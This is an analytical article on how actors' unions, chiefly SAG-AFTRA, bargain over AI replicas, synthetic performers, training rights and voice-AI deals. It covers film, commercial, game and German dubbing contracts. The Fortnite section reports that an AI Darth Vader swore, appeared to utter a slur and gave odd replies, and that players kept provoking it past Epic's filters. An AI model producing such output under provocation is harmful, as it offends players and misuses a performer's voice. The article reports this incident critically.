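The actors got more out of that exchange than the writers did. A studio that licenses scripts only has to attend a meeting, whereas a producer that uses a Synthetic has to justify it and can lose in arbitration. The rule may be stricter than the fee would have been, since a producer could have paid the fee and used as many synthetic performers as it liked. But the fee would have been certain, without the union having to win an argument about value each time. A large studio with good lawyers may be willing to risk arbitration on a film that saves enough in wages.

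### Why the training terms are thin

The 2023 contract devoted several pages to replicas and one short paragraph to training. Producers agreed to meet regularly with the union to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for footage used to train systems for making synthetic performers. In a summary of the deal for the Production Guild, Tim Carter listed capturing performances to train machines generally as outside the contract's scope. In 2026 the union added only a notice-and-discuss clause like the writers', but covering performances.

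Many members had wanted more, but SAG-AFTRA told them that an outright ban on training "was not something that we could achieve in this round", and that neither the writers nor the directors had obtained one. The courts and the Copyright Office were considering whether training requires consent, and the union said it could revisit the topic if they found that it does. It also said it was not entirely clear which uses of AI are mandatory subjects of bargaining.

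The difference also comes from the kind of work involved. A replica replaces one identifiable person for a countable number of days, so a producer knows whom to ask for consent and a union knows what to charge. When a developer trains a model on ten thousand films, nobody can say which actor's work produced a given result or how many days of employment it replaced. Existing rules for wages and clips provided a basis for the replica terms, but not for training.

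Court rulings may not help actors much, however. Even if judges decide that training on films requires permission, the right to grant it would normally belong to the studio. Actors would benefit only indirectly, because their union could demand a share of what developers pay for licences. They would still need bargaining or new legislation to gain the right to give or refuse consent themselves.

### Arguments over the wording

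Critics in 2023 worried about the consent rule's central phrase, "reasonably specific description of the intended use". Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations* counted it five times in the union's summary and called much of the language vague. Erik Passoja, a union member and convention delegate, told LAist, a Los Angeles public radio newsroom, that "a lot of people are scared right now".

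The union answered that there was enough legal precedent for an arbitrator to read "reasonably specific" as requiring a specific description. That is optimistic, because arbitrators generally try to give every word of a contract some effect, and "reasonably" most naturally gives the producer some leeway. "Any use in the picture" would not be specific enough, but "additional dialogue as the story requires" might be. The Los Angeles Times article *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023) reported that Crabtree-Ireland and Fran Drescher, then the union's president, nonetheless defended the AI terms as the best deal available.

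In 2026 the argument moved to the phrase "significant additional value". Critics inside the union thought it too vague to hold up and expected studios to test its limits, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026). Crabtree-Ireland replied to such doubts that vagueness also worries companies, because a producer that uses a Synthetic cannot know what an arbitrator will decide. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the process would let both sides work out the rules on real projects and make them more concrete in the next contract.

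Crabtree-Ireland's argument is plausible while the rule is untested, but it depends heavily on the first few cases. If an arbitrator accepts a weak justification or awards only an actor's normal pay, producers will know that the risk is small. The union could not strike over the issue until 2030. The studios asked for the four-year term to make the industry more stable, and according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the union agreed only after the studios made the extra year worthwhile for members.

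Members ratified the contract on 4 June 2026 by 91.42% to 8.58%, on a turnout of 19.25%, according to Flook's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify 2026 TV/Theatrical Agreement with AMPTP Through 2030*. About 18% of eligible members voted for it. The vote is also poor evidence of what actors think of the AI terms, because the same ballot covered annual raises of 3% and a plan to merge the union's two pension funds. The union's national board had backed the deal by 89%, and a handful of its members objected to the pension merger, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*.

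## Permission before training: the advertising contract and the voice companies

Advertisers agreed to something close to a ban on AI training in SAG-AFTRA's Commercials Contract, a year before the union told its film and television members that such a ban was out of reach. The contract covers actors in advertisements, including those who only supply a voice. The union negotiates it with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for major advertisers and advertising agencies. The current version runs from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2028. Members approved it by 96.90% to 3.10%, as the union's negotiators Von Till, Fritch and Crabtree-Ireland (2025) announced.

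### The training clause

The clause is on the last page of a 55-page memorandum of agreement published by SAG-AFTRA (2025). A producer, meaning an advertiser or agency that has signed the contract, may not train generative AI on the "results and proceeds" of performers' work, or authorise anyone else to do so, without the union's consent. "Results and proceeds" is a standard phrase in entertainment contracts for whatever a performer's services produce, so it should cover unused takes as well as the finished advertisement. A footnote extends the rule to older recordings, whose status the writers' clause left open.

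The memorandum requires the union's consent for AI training, so an actor cannot sell an advertiser the right to train on her commercials, and she cannot stop the training if the union agrees to it. Before the vote, SAG-AFTRA told members that companies could not train on members' data "without union consent". When it announced the result, it wrote only "without consent", which an actor could easily take to mean her own.

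This protects her from pressure to sign a form on the day of the shoot. It also makes her depend on union officials, because the clause does not require them to consult the performers concerned or hold a vote. The clause sets no fee. The union can name a price for its consent, but the contract does not specify how much the performers would receive.

The rule applies only to generative AI, which the contract distinguishes from "traditional AI" such as visual-effects software, so an advertiser could still train a model to predict which commercials will sell the most. The rule also overlaps with the rules on replicas. Read literally, it treats a producer that tunes a generative model on one actor's footage to build her replica as training generative AI, so the producer would need the union's consent as well as hers. The parties probably didn't intend that, since they wrote a detailed consent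 procedure for replicas, and an arbitrator would probably apply that procedure alone.

The only express exception is for sales. A producer may still transfer its rights in a commercial, and is then no longer responsible for how the buyer uses it in training. The buyer must sign a form accepting that each commercial remains subject to the union contract under which it was made. The training rule should therefore bind the buyer of a commercial made in 2026. The buyer of one made in 2018 could argue that the contract at that time had no such rule and that the footnote bound only the seller. An advertiser could not disguise an ordinary training licence as a sale, because the form is for transfers of exclusive rights. The 2026 film contract is stricter about the sale of replicas, because the seller remains liable unless the union approves the buyer.

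### Whether the clause reaches an AI vendor

An advertiser's AI vendor has not signed the contract, so the union cannot take it to arbitration and can enforce the clause only against the producer. If an agency uploads last year's campaign to a video-generation service whose terms allow training on customer uploads, it has probably authorised the training by accepting those terms, and the union can bring a claim against the agency. If the vendor trains on the footage in breach of its own terms, or a developer scrapes the commercial from the web, the producer has not authorised the training and the union has no claim under this clause.

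Posting commercials online is a harder case, because a video site's terms may let its owner train on uploads and an advertiser can hardly avoid such sites. The union could argue that the advertiser knowingly accepted those terms. The advertiser could reply that both sides negotiated detailed fees for online advertising, so they cannot have meant to forbid it.

The union would also struggle to discover a breach. The contract does not require producers to report training or licences, although a joint committee must meet to discuss how producers use generative AI. A producer must open its relevant records once there is a grievance or an alleged dispute, but the union first needs a reason to suspect something. The two sides also plan an automated service to monitor the use of commercials, which could catch an advertisement that runs after its rights expire but not training on a vendor's servers.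 The studios' clause is weaker overall but better on this point, because it requires a studio to write to the union. A claim over training must come within four years of when the performer knew or should have known about the training, and the contract does not set an amount for damages.

Advertisers may have agreed to all this because they gave up little. Their chief negotiator, Stacy Marcus, is a partner at the law firm DLA Piper. The firm's summary of the main changes, *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025), details the payments for replicas and synthetic performers but omits the training clause. Advertisers make commercials to sell other things, and few plan to earn money from old ones. Studios see their libraries as assets that AI companies might pay for, so they have much more to lose from a union veto. The Commercials Contract is therefore better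 evidence that such a clause can be written than that studios would accept one.

### What replicas and synthetic performers cost

A performer in a commercial earns a session fee for the work, use fees while the commercial runs, and holding fees that keep it available to the advertiser. When a producer uses a replica for a performance she would otherwise have given in person, the producer must pay her 1.5 times the union minimum session fee for each commercial, plus the use and holding fees she would have earned in person. The producer may count one session fee towards the use fees.

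If the session fee were a round $800 and the advertisement ran for a year on streaming platforms, which costs $10,000, she would receive $1,200 for the replica's session and $9,200 for use, or $10,400 before holding fees and benefit contributions. The extra half fee reduces the temptation to use a replica just to save on wages, though the producer may still save on travel, crew and studio time.

Under the Joint Policy Committee's *2025 2028 AI Dynamic Audio Waiver Year Two* (2026), a producer that has a performer's written consent pays one session fee for each audio commercial it creates with a replica of her voice. The producer owes the fee wherever the recordings used to make the replica came from, even if she made them outside any union contract.

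As in film, the performer must agree to a "reasonably specific description" of what the replica will do. The Commercials Contract gives an example in which a performer agrees that her replica may float, to represent the lightness of a brand of yogurt. The advertiser may then show the replica riding a magic carpet without asking again, because that still conveys floating. It may not show the replica meditating on a mountain, change the colour of its eyes or give it a different accent. The same consent can cover future commercials for the same advertiser and product line, but only if production starts while the advertiser may still use the original commercial, normally within 24 months.

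Unlike the film contract, the advertising contract also sets an end date for consent to a replica. When the permitted period ends for the last commercial that used the replica, the producer must delete every copy of the replica and certify this in writing within 90 days, unless the performer agrees to let the producer keep it. The producer may keep the finished commercials.

Advertisers must also pay to use synthetic performers. They accepted a version of the "Tilly tax" a year before the studios rejected it. If a commercial includes at least one human actor on camera, the producer may add a synthetic performer by paying 1.5 session fees and benefit contributions. The money goes to the union's benefit plans, since there is no performer to receive it.

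The wording doesn't make clear how much the producer owes beyond that. The producer must pay "1.5 session fees and contributions". On the narrow reading, any use and holding fees that a human would have earned are used only to calculate the contributions. On the wide reading, the producer must also pay those fees. For the streaming commercial above, an advertiser represented by the Joint Policy Committee contributes at 19.95%, so it would owe about $3,400 on the narrow reading and about $13,400 on the wide one. The union told members that the contract had "removed economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers", which fits the larger figure.

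Another provision suggests that producers ordinarily owe less than everything a human performer would have earned. The contract forbids a producer to use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy", and a producer who does so must pay the plans that full amount, including use and holding fees. If producers already owed all of that in the ordinary case, the penalty would add almost nothing.

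A commercial with no humans in it has no fixed charge, so the producer and the union must negotiate the contribution, "if any". An advertiser might therefore pay less for an all-synthetic cast than for one with a single human actor, although the rule against using synthetics to save money would still apply. If the producer creates the synthetic by putting a real performer's name, photograph or recording into the prompt, it must get that performer's consent and pay her at least one session fee.

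### Replica Studios and the three-year licence

The union called the 2025 training clause the first restriction on using performers' work to train AI. It was the first in the union's industry-wide contracts, but the union had already limited training in a deal with a single AI company sixteen months earlier. The Commercials Contract would have been poorly suited to such deals because the union reserves the right to reject any signatory that is not a genuine producer of commercials. AI companies have instead signed separate agreements.

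Replica Studios, founded in Brisbane in 2018, sold AI voices to makers of games, films and animations. Its agreement with SAG-AFTRA, announced in January 2024, let it replicate union performers' voices and license the replicas to game developers. According to the union's announcement, Replica needed a performer's informed consent and had to let her opt out of the replica's continued use in new works. It also had to pass the agreement's duties on to its licensees. Game Developer reported that Replica had to delete the replica once the project or contract ended.

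The agreement treated training as a separate use with its own time limit. The National Association of Voice Actors, an advocacy group, explained the periods to performers in its presentation *Replica Studios AMA* (2024). A performer could consent to the development of a model for one year, and to the use of her recordings in a foundational model for three years. A foundational voice model is a general speech model, trained on many voices, from which a company builds the replica of a particular person. Replica also needed consent to use existing recordings.

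Renewing the training licence for another three years cost half the fee for a four-hour session. At the time that fee was $956.75, so a performer who recorded one session and renewed twice would have received:

- $956.75 for the session, which covered the first three years;
- $478.375 for the second three years;
- $478.375 for the third.

That comes to $1,913.50 for nine years of training use, or about $213 a year, at constant rates and before benefit contributions. But the session fee also paid for a morning's work in the studio, so the renewals, at about $159 a year, better show the price of training alone.

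This is a small sum for a recording that might help a company generate speech indefinitely. But a studio performer is not guaranteed even that, and under the film contract's notice-and-discuss clause she may receive nothing for the whole nine years. The Replica performer could also refuse to renew at the minimum rate every three years and ask for more if the model turned out to be valuable. Her bargaining power would depend on whether the company could remove her recordings from a model it had already trained.

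The nine-year figure also depends on the company and its terms lasting nine years. According to GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members*, the union called the agreement "experimental" and gave it a one-year term. A performer could therefore grant a training licence that lasted longer than the contract setting its renewal price.

### What happened to Replica Studios

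It is unclear whether the parties renewed the agreement when its year ended in January 2025. Replica closed its service on 30 June 2025, after failing to reach profitability or raise enough money, and looked for a buyer, according to MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* (2025). The article covers refunds and the customers who had to download their data, but not the performers' recordings. If the company kept to the agreement, it deleted their replicas. No announcement confirmed this, and a buyer might have wanted the recordings and any model trained on them most. A performer whose consent had two years left would have had to ask a company that no longer operated whether it had deleted their replica.

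Many voice actors had objected to the deal long before that. The union said in its bulletin that its voiceover members had approved it. Performers replied on social media that nobody had consulted them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's article *Whose voice is it anyway*. In response, the union published the full terms and a summary.

Both accounts can be true, because the union approves a deal with one company differently from an industry-wide contract. According to NAVA's presentation, union staff usually negotiate such a deal on the basis of existing agreements, and then the national board or a smaller executive committee approves it without a vote of the members. There are exceptions, such as the union's agreement with Netflix, which went to a full referendum. But a performer who first heard of the Replica deal from a press release had some reason to feel left out.

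The union stressed that the deal was separate from its contract with the big game companies, which it was still negotiating. In its message to members, SAG-AFTRA presented the Replica terms as a step towards protections for the whole industry. PC Gamer was scornful of Replica's sample voices, but its writer wondered in *Actors union SAG-AFTRA announces ethical AI agreement with Replica* whether licensing might be the only real choice actors have.

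A vote would not have solved the harder problem, which is the deal's effect on actors who refused to join it. Replica could use only the voices of performers who agreed, but a game studio that bought a licensed AI voice might then hire one fewer actor, and that actor might be someone who had refused. Individual consent doesn't protect her from this. An industry-wide contract can do a little more, because it can tax or restrict the use of synthetic voices no matter who supplied the recordings, as the Commercials Contract does.

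### Narrativ: approval for each advertisement

Narrativ, whose agreement followed in August 2024, runs an online marketplace for audio advertising. A performer supplies a short recording, Narrativ makes a replica of her voice, and brands ask to use it. Each request must identify the product and include a draft of the advertisement, according to SAG-AFTRA. The performer can decline it, exclude whole categories of advertising in advance, and set any price above the union minimum. If she leaves the platform, Narrativ must delete the replica and the recordings used to make it.

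This is a much stricter form of consent than Replica's, and it works because the voice in every advertisement is still hers. A brand wants a recognisable performer to read a particular script, so she has something specific to approve. She could not feasibly approve every sentence from a general speech model trained on thousands of voices.

Narrativ's terms also cover companies that have not signed a union contract. Under the addendum published by SAG-AFTRA (2024), a signatory advertiser that hires the replica is the employer. If a non-signatory hires it, Narrativ signs a union contract for that one production and takes on the employer's duties, so the performer always has a signatory to pursue.

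The addendum covered only audio commercials and expired on 31 March 2025, as the Joint Policy Committee told advertisers in its *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract*. The parties agreed to discuss renewing it.

### Ethovox: a share of the revenue

The voice actor Cissy Jones co-founded Ethovox to build a foundational voice model from the recordings of performers who had agreed to take part. SAG-AFTRA announced its agreement with the company in October 2024 and quoted Jones describing Ethovox as the only voice AI company that voice actors own and manage. By definition, the model may not reproduce any individual's recognisable voice. The company would license it to others as a basis for making replicas, and does not intend the public to use it directly.

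SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024) requires that a performer receive at least $563 for the first hour of recording and $148 for each further half hour, or $1,451 for four hours. To use an existing recording, Ethovox needs the performer's written consent and must pay her at least the one-hour fee.

The bigger difference from Replica is that Ethovox must pay performers at least 3.6% of the gross revenue from the model for as long as it uses the model. The money is divided according to how many hours of each person's speech the model contains. Because the share comes out of revenue, performers get paid even if the company makes a loss.

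The value of her share depends on the model's revenue and total hours of speech, which nobody can know in advance. Suppose the model contains 1,000 hours of speech, four of them hers, and brings in $2 million a year. The performers' pool would be $72,000 a year, and she would receive $288 of it. Over nine years that would come to $2,592, which with her $1,451 makes $4,043, roughly twice the Replica figure. At about $1.1 million a year in revenue, her annual share would match the $159 a year that a Replica renewal paid. But if Ethovox recorded 10,000 hours and earned the same $2 million, her share would fall to about $29 a year. Each new recording reduces the other performers' shares unless it also brings in more customers.

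Ethovox must report its revenue from the model every quarter and open its unredacted books within 90 days of a request, so the union can check the figures. Penalties on late shares can eventually double the debt. The union may also demand financial guarantees, which would matter if Ethovox ran short of money, as Replica did.

Performers give up more control in return for the revenue share. Their consent lasts for as long as Ethovox uses the model, with no renewal date at which they can refuse. The main exception is that if Ethovox sells or transfers its rights, the performers' consent lapses until the buyer signs up to the same obligations and the union accepts its signature. The union may refuse for any reason, whereas under the film contract it may not unreasonably withhold approval of a sale of replicas.

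The agreement was due to expire on 31 October 2025 unless both sides extended it. Expiry would end Ethovox's right to use recordings to create a model. It should not end the payments, since Ethovox promised those for as long as it uses the model, although the contract does not name them among the terms that survive. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), SAG-AFTRA told members that the payments last for the life of the model, which would help a performer who had to argue that they continue after expiry.

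Other unions may find the 3.6% useful as a published price for a share in a trained model, something the studios declined to give the writers in 2026. SAG-AFTRA itself could not easily cite the figure in arbitration as proof of what performers should be paid, because the two sides agreed that the contract is "non-citable and non-precedential".

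## Video games: live replicas and consent that stops during a strike

A performer on Narrativ can read the draft of each advertisement before her replica records it. In a video game, a replica can also speak live. A player asks a character a question through a microphone, a language model writes a reply, and speech software delivers it in the performer's voice. SAG-AFTRA's contract for games, the Interactive Media Agreement, calls this real-time generation. The performer can't read these replies in advance, so the contract is a good test of whether consent can govern what a model later generates.

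### The strike of 2024–25

The previous games contract was due to expire in November 2022. Talks on a new one failed, and the union struck on 26 July 2024, with AI as the main sticking point. Individual developers could keep working with union actors by signing SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement*, which gives a fair idea of what the union wanted. Under it, an actor's consent to a replica was suspended during any lawful strike. The developer had to tell her in advance if her character's dialogue was religious, supported a political position or disparaged a protected group. After release, it had to give her a list of the shots or lines made with her replica.

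The large companies, including Activision, Disney, EA and Epic Games, reached a tentative deal with the union in June 2025, as Game Informer (2025) reported. The strike ended on 11 June after 320 days. Members ratified the contract on 9 July with 95.04% of the vote, according to Comics Beat. Like the later film vote, this one covered much more than AI, including an immediate 15.17% raise. The contract runs until 31 October 2028.

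### Which replicas count

SAG-AFTRA published the companies' final offer of 9 May 2025 as *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), and the agreement kept its main definitions. A vocal digital replica generates speech that the performer never recorded. It must draw primarily on her work under the games contract and be "objectively identifiable" as her, including in character. A visual digital replica does the same for her appearance, but only in scripted cinematic content, the film-like scenes between stretches of gameplay. An independently created replica is made from other material, such as a podcast interview, or by typing her name into an AI generator.

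The "objectively identifiable" test matters a great deal in games because most actors play characters who do not sound or look like them. In its March proposals, SAG-AFTRA (2025) asked for a test that a company's own records, such as the actor's employment contract, could satisfy. The companies refused. If a studio blended two actors' voices to make a troll, its records would name both actors, but a listener might recognise neither. The union warned that blended voices could fall outside the definition. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) notes that the final contract leaves the phrase undefined, so an arbitrator may have to decide whether an ordinary player must be able to recognise the actor or whether recognition by a close colleague is enough.

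This test does the least for actors who supply characters' movements, since few people can identify someone by how they move. The final offer included a separate payment for these actors. A company that reuses a recorded performance in another game pays 125% of scale, the union's minimum session fee, for each session worked, or 135% if it pays later. In its notes on the talks, the union called this an "in-perpetuity buyout".

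### What an actor signs and what she earns

The consent rules largely follow the film contract's. They require a separate signature and a "reasonably specific description" of the use, and they limit how companies can seek consent to later projects when hiring. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the company must also disclose whether the replica will speak live and whether the role involves sensitive content such as profanity or racial slurs.

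When a company generates speech before a game's release, it owes the actor one session fee for every 300 lines or part of 300. A line is about ten words, or a single sound such as a monster's grunt. If a studio uses an actor's replica to give a blacksmith character 1,000 extra lines, it owes the actor four session fees.

The number of lines a live replica will speak can't be known in advance, so the contract sets a flat minimum payment. The minimum is 7.5 times scale, according to the union's announcement, reproduced in Graphic Policy's *The SAG-AFTRA National Board Approves the Interactive Media Agreement* (2025). The companies' final offer had the same figure. The union's examples during the talks put scale at roughly $1,000, which would make the minimum about $7,500, enough for 2,250 lines at the ordinary rate. The union remarked that a live character might say a hundred lines or a million,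 and a million would cost about $3.3 million at the ordinary rate. The companies could fairly reply that every player may hear a recorded line, while only one player or a small group hears a live one. But the payment does not grow with the game's popularity or lifespan, and some online games run for a decade or more.

Within 90 days of release, the company must report which characters used the replica and how it calculated the payment. Disputes go to an arbitrator from an agreed list of people with relevant expertise. By March, both sides had accepted that the arbitrator could award only money, so an actor who wins cannot make the company stop using the replica.

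### From the final offer to the agreement

The two sides began far apart on live speech. In March, the union wanted consent that lasted five years at a time, a payment of five times scale for each year of use, and an annual count of lines spoken. The companies offered a single payment of five times scale for permanent rights that included unlimited dialogue generated during production.

SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) records that the union then gave up the time limit and the annual payment. It accepted that switching the feature off might be too difficult and costly for the companies. Over ten years, the March proposal would have paid an actor at least fifty times scale, compared with the 7.5 times she now gets. The union still asked that the clause on live speech expire with the contract, so that it could negotiate a new price once it knew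 more. The companies' final offer a week later included the higher minimum but no expiry.

The final offer appears to drop another company proposal, a buyout at six times scale for unlimited generated dialogue. The union had objected that companies would offer the buyout only to actors who would have earned more without it, because paying everyone else by the line was cheaper.

The main improvements after 9 May concern independently created replicas. The final offer set no minimum payment for them, even for live speech, but Davis+Gilbert reports that the agreed minimum for live speech covers them too. The firm also says that even a "de minimis" use of recordings made under the games contract now moves a replica into the better-protected category, whereas the companies had wanted the category to depend on where most of the material came from. Other exceptions stayed, including one that lets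 a company use a replica for rough pre-production work, without asking the actor, in a franchise the actor has worked on.

When the union strikes a game, an actor's consent to new replica material for that game is automatically suspended. If a game is exempt from the strike, she can suspend her consent by written notice. These rules changed more in the weeks before the final offer than after it. The companies had wanted her to repay part of her fee before suspending consent, which the union said could mean handing back $6,000 or more per game to avoid breaking her own strike. The final offer seems to have replaced that condition with a right for the company to finish generating material it had already paid her for.

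Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025), which describes the union's summary of the deal, reports that the agreement kept one exception. A performer cannot revoke consent during a strike once a company has built her replica into a game for live speech. Companies must stop using replicas to record new lines in a struck game, but a live replica can keep generating them.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

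On 16 May 2025, a week after the final offer, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online game Fortnite. Players who recruited him to their team could speak to him, and he answered in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had played the part in the *Star Wars* films and died in 2024. In *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), Epic thanked Jones's estate and named the software it used, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a speech model from ElevenLabs. Jones's family said in a statement that he had "always wanted fans of all ages to continue to experience" Vader's voice. Disney, which owns the character, said it had consulted them closely. Jones had reportedly signed over the AI rights to his voice, and in 2022 he worked with the Ukrainian company Respeecher on a younger version of it for a *Star Wars* television series.

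Problems began within hours. Vader swore back at a player who swore at him, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. In another clip he appeared to say an anti-gay slur, which Epic attributed to a player's prompt about "carcinogens". He also gave odd replies, such as calling Spanish "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders" when asked about it.

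Epic's instructions to the model had prohibited sexual and romantic language, politics and much else, and the company had added filters. Aftermath's *Fortnite’s AI Darth Vader Has, Predictably, Been A Comedy Of Errors* quotes Epic as saying it fixed the swearing within 30 minutes. Vader would leave the team of players who kept provoking him, and parents got a new control over AI features. But Kotaku reported that players still found ways to make him say slurs after the first fix.

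On 19 May, SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. SAG-AFTRA's *Charge Against Employer* (2025) alleged that Llama had used AI voices to replace union members' work in Fortnite without notice or bargaining. In a public statement, SAG-AFTRA welcomed estates' control over replicas and said it was protecting the actors who had previously imitated Vader's voice in games. It did not object on Jones's behalf. Epic's position was that the strike did not cover Fortnite, which came out years before the strike began.

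The Board never ruled on the charge. NLRB's *Llama Productions LLC* (2025) shows that the Board approved a request to withdraw the charge on 16 July, a week after members ratified the new contract, and closed the case. The timing suggests that the charge was withdrawn because the wider dispute had ended, though the docket records no reason. It is still legally unsettled whether a signatory must bargain before replacing voice actors with a replica of somebody else.

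Epic continued with the idea in April 2026, when it let outside creators put live AI-voiced characters into the Fortnite games they build, as Outlook Respawn's *Epic Launches AI Voice NPCs & Disney Shooter in Fortnite UEFN* (2026) reported. A new rule bans medical advice and virtual romance, and Epic can permanently ban people who try to get around the filters.

### What the family's consent settled

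The family's permission settled whether Epic could use Jones's voice, and for which character. That is an achievement, given how many voices have been cloned without permission. Asking for permission also gave the family a chance to refuse.

The family's consent did not settle what the voice would say. Nathan Grayson argued in Aftermath that the family had endorsed Darth Vader and that players got "a pliant puppet" with his voice. This is a little harsh, since Vader is not a polite character and the family knew he would converse with players. A better consent form would not have prevented the slurs, because Epic had already tried to block them. The failure was in the software, which the family did not control.

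The family's consent also did not protect the actors who used to imitate Vader. They lost the work, and nobody needed their permission because the replica was not of them. The film contract's rule on synthetic performers would not have helped, because it covers characters who resemble no real person. In March the union had asked the games companies for a list of all the characters they generated with AI. The final offer included only an acknowledgment that such characters might affect employment.

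Even the new contract might not cover a similar case. It covers an independently created replica only if the performer has worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years, which leaves out many dead and retired stars. A company also needs no further consent from a performer if it gets the replica from a vendor she has authorised. State law may still protect her or her estate in either case, but the union would have little to enforce.

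### Agreeing to a script, a range of uses or a system

An actor who agrees to a script knows the words she will say. She can refuse a line or ask for a different one, and if the company changes the script later, anyone can compare the two versions.

Most replica clauses ask a performer to agree to a range of uses without knowing the exact lines. She might allow her replica to play the blacksmith in one game, with mild swearing and no slurs. Somebody at the studio writes or selects each line and can check it against the description before release. If a line breaks the terms, the union can identify the line and the company that approved it. The "reasonably specific description" was made for this situation and works tolerably well in it.

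A live replica removes that check because the model composes replies that nobody reads before players hear them. Players supply half of the conversation, and some try to provoke the worst possible answer. The union conceded in its March chart that it is "impossible to know in advance" what a live replica will say. Although the company can describe the blacksmith, it cannot predict what he will say when a player asks him about an election.

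An improviser who takes suggestions from an audience also agrees to perform without knowing what she will say, but she hears each suggestion and can decline it or stop. The actor behind a live replica has handed that judgement to the company's engineers. To consent meaningfully, she would need to know what topics the system blocks, how the company tested it and who can shut it down, but the disclosures in the games contract are mostly about the role.

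### Limits, vetoes, reports and suspension

A content limit is the easiest control to write. Slator reports that consent becomes invalid if the use of the replica no longer matches the description, so an actor who was promised that the replica would not use slurs could argue that a single slur ended the company's permission. The company would answer that it had forbidden slurs and that a player had tricked the model. An arbitrator might accept either argument, and could in any case award only money for a harm that is hard to price. A duty to act, such as testing the replica before release and fixing reported problems within a day, would be easier to judge. Epic's 30-minute fix would have met that deadline, though players later found other gaps.

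An actor cannot approve each sentence a live replica speaks, because the replica replies in real time. She can refuse live use altogether when the company discloses it, at the risk of losing the job, but she has no chance to refuse after hearing how the replica behaves. The union's five-year limit would have given her that chance, but the union gave it up in May, along with other terms.

Reporting is weak for a different reason. The usage report comes only once, within 90 days of release, though a live character may keep talking for years. It does not have to include anything the character said, and sometimes there may be no record to include. Disney stated that Epic does not store audio or transcripts of players' conversations with Vader. That is sensible for a game that children play, but it leaves an actor with no way to check what her voice has been used to say. According to Epic Games'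 *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?*, players can report a reply, but the reports go to Epic's staff. A contract could require companies to send the union a regular summary of these complaints, without the players' names. The annual line count that the union sought in March would have helped it set a price, but would not have shown what the characters said.

Suspension is the most promising control because it does not depend on anyone reading the replies. In July 2024, SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive* (2024) listed a replica's work among the services members would withhold in a strike. The companies later argued that live replicas should be exempt because turning them off would be difficult and expensive, and the union accepted that argument on 2 May 2025. Two weeks later, Epic took half an hour to change how Vader talked to players everywhere.

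The comparison is not quite fair, because tightening a filter is simpler than removing a voice, and players who bought a game might be angry to find its main character silent. The companies' objection is strongest for games that nobody maintains, but the union's March proposal had already exempted those. Live speech usually depends on a remote server, as Game File noted, and for a game like Fortnite the company can stop sending requests to it, so the burden there looks mostly commercial. If the union strikes when the contract expires in October 2028, companies will be able to keep running every live replica they have already put into a game.

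## Dubbing and screen actors in Germany and Britain

American game actors can suspend their consent to a replica during a strike because a union calls the strike and the companies have agreed to the suspension. German dubbing actors who objected to an AI clause from Netflix in January 2026 had no such support, because Germany's actors' union had negotiated the clause, so they turned down Netflix work individually.

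Dubbing is a profession of its own in Germany, and the same actor often voices a foreign star for years. Matti Klemm, for example, is the German voice of Jason Momoa and Mahershala Ali. A dubbing studio hires the actor, who signs Netflix's standard Assignment of Rights Agreement (AOR).

### What Netflix and the union agreed

The union, Bundesverband Schauspiel (BFFS), made its first deal with Netflix in December 2023, on extra payments for successful titles. The deal was a joint remuneration rule, which under German copyright law lets associations of creators settle fair pay with the companies that use their work. Such a rule can cover freelancers, unlike an ordinary union contract. *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (Netflix and BFFS, 2025) added AI terms to the deal. This supplement binds only Netflix and BFFS, but they agreed to write its terms into the standard AOR, so dubbing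 actors get them whether or not they belong to BFFS.

Under these terms, using a replica of an actor's recognisable voice for a character she was not hired to play requires her separate and explicit consent. The same goes for a synthetic voice generated from her recordings, even one that resembles no real person. SAG-AFTRA's film contract gives actors no comparable veto over synthetic performers. Digital editing needs consent only if it substantially changes the dialogue, and not when the change is necessary to sell the title in a particular market.

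A further paragraph contains a general consent, which heise online's *Clauses in Netflix's new voice actor contract unlawful* quotes in English. The actor grants "the necessary consents", "to the extent required", for the use of her recordings so that Netflix can "work with powerful AI systems", optimise them, improve their quality and go on using them "for its purposes". The word "training" does not appear, but improving an AI system with recordings will usually mean training it on them.

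The Netflix clause covers in-house training, which the Writers Guild's notice clause does not. The phrase "for its purposes" probably rules out licensing the recordings for another company's public product. The phrase "to the extent required" lets Netflix argue that it never needed consent, since EU copyright law allows some training unless the rights holder objects.

The supplement sets no payment for any AI use, and the general consent has no end date. According to heise online, the AOR gives Netflix its rights for at least 50 years.

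The general consent is hard to reconcile with the rule on synthetic voices. Suppose Netflix trains a speech model on recordings of 2,000 dubbing actors, and the model produces a new voice for a minor character. Read literally, the rule would require Netflix to get consent from all 2,000, because it generated the voice using part of each actor's recordings. Netflix could answer that the rule covers only a voice made directly from one actor's recordings, since otherwise the general consent would be nearly useless for dubbing. The actors' reading is stronger, because the supplement expressly preserves the separate consent rules. But an actor who hears the new voice cannot tell whether her recordings were used to make it.

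### The boycott

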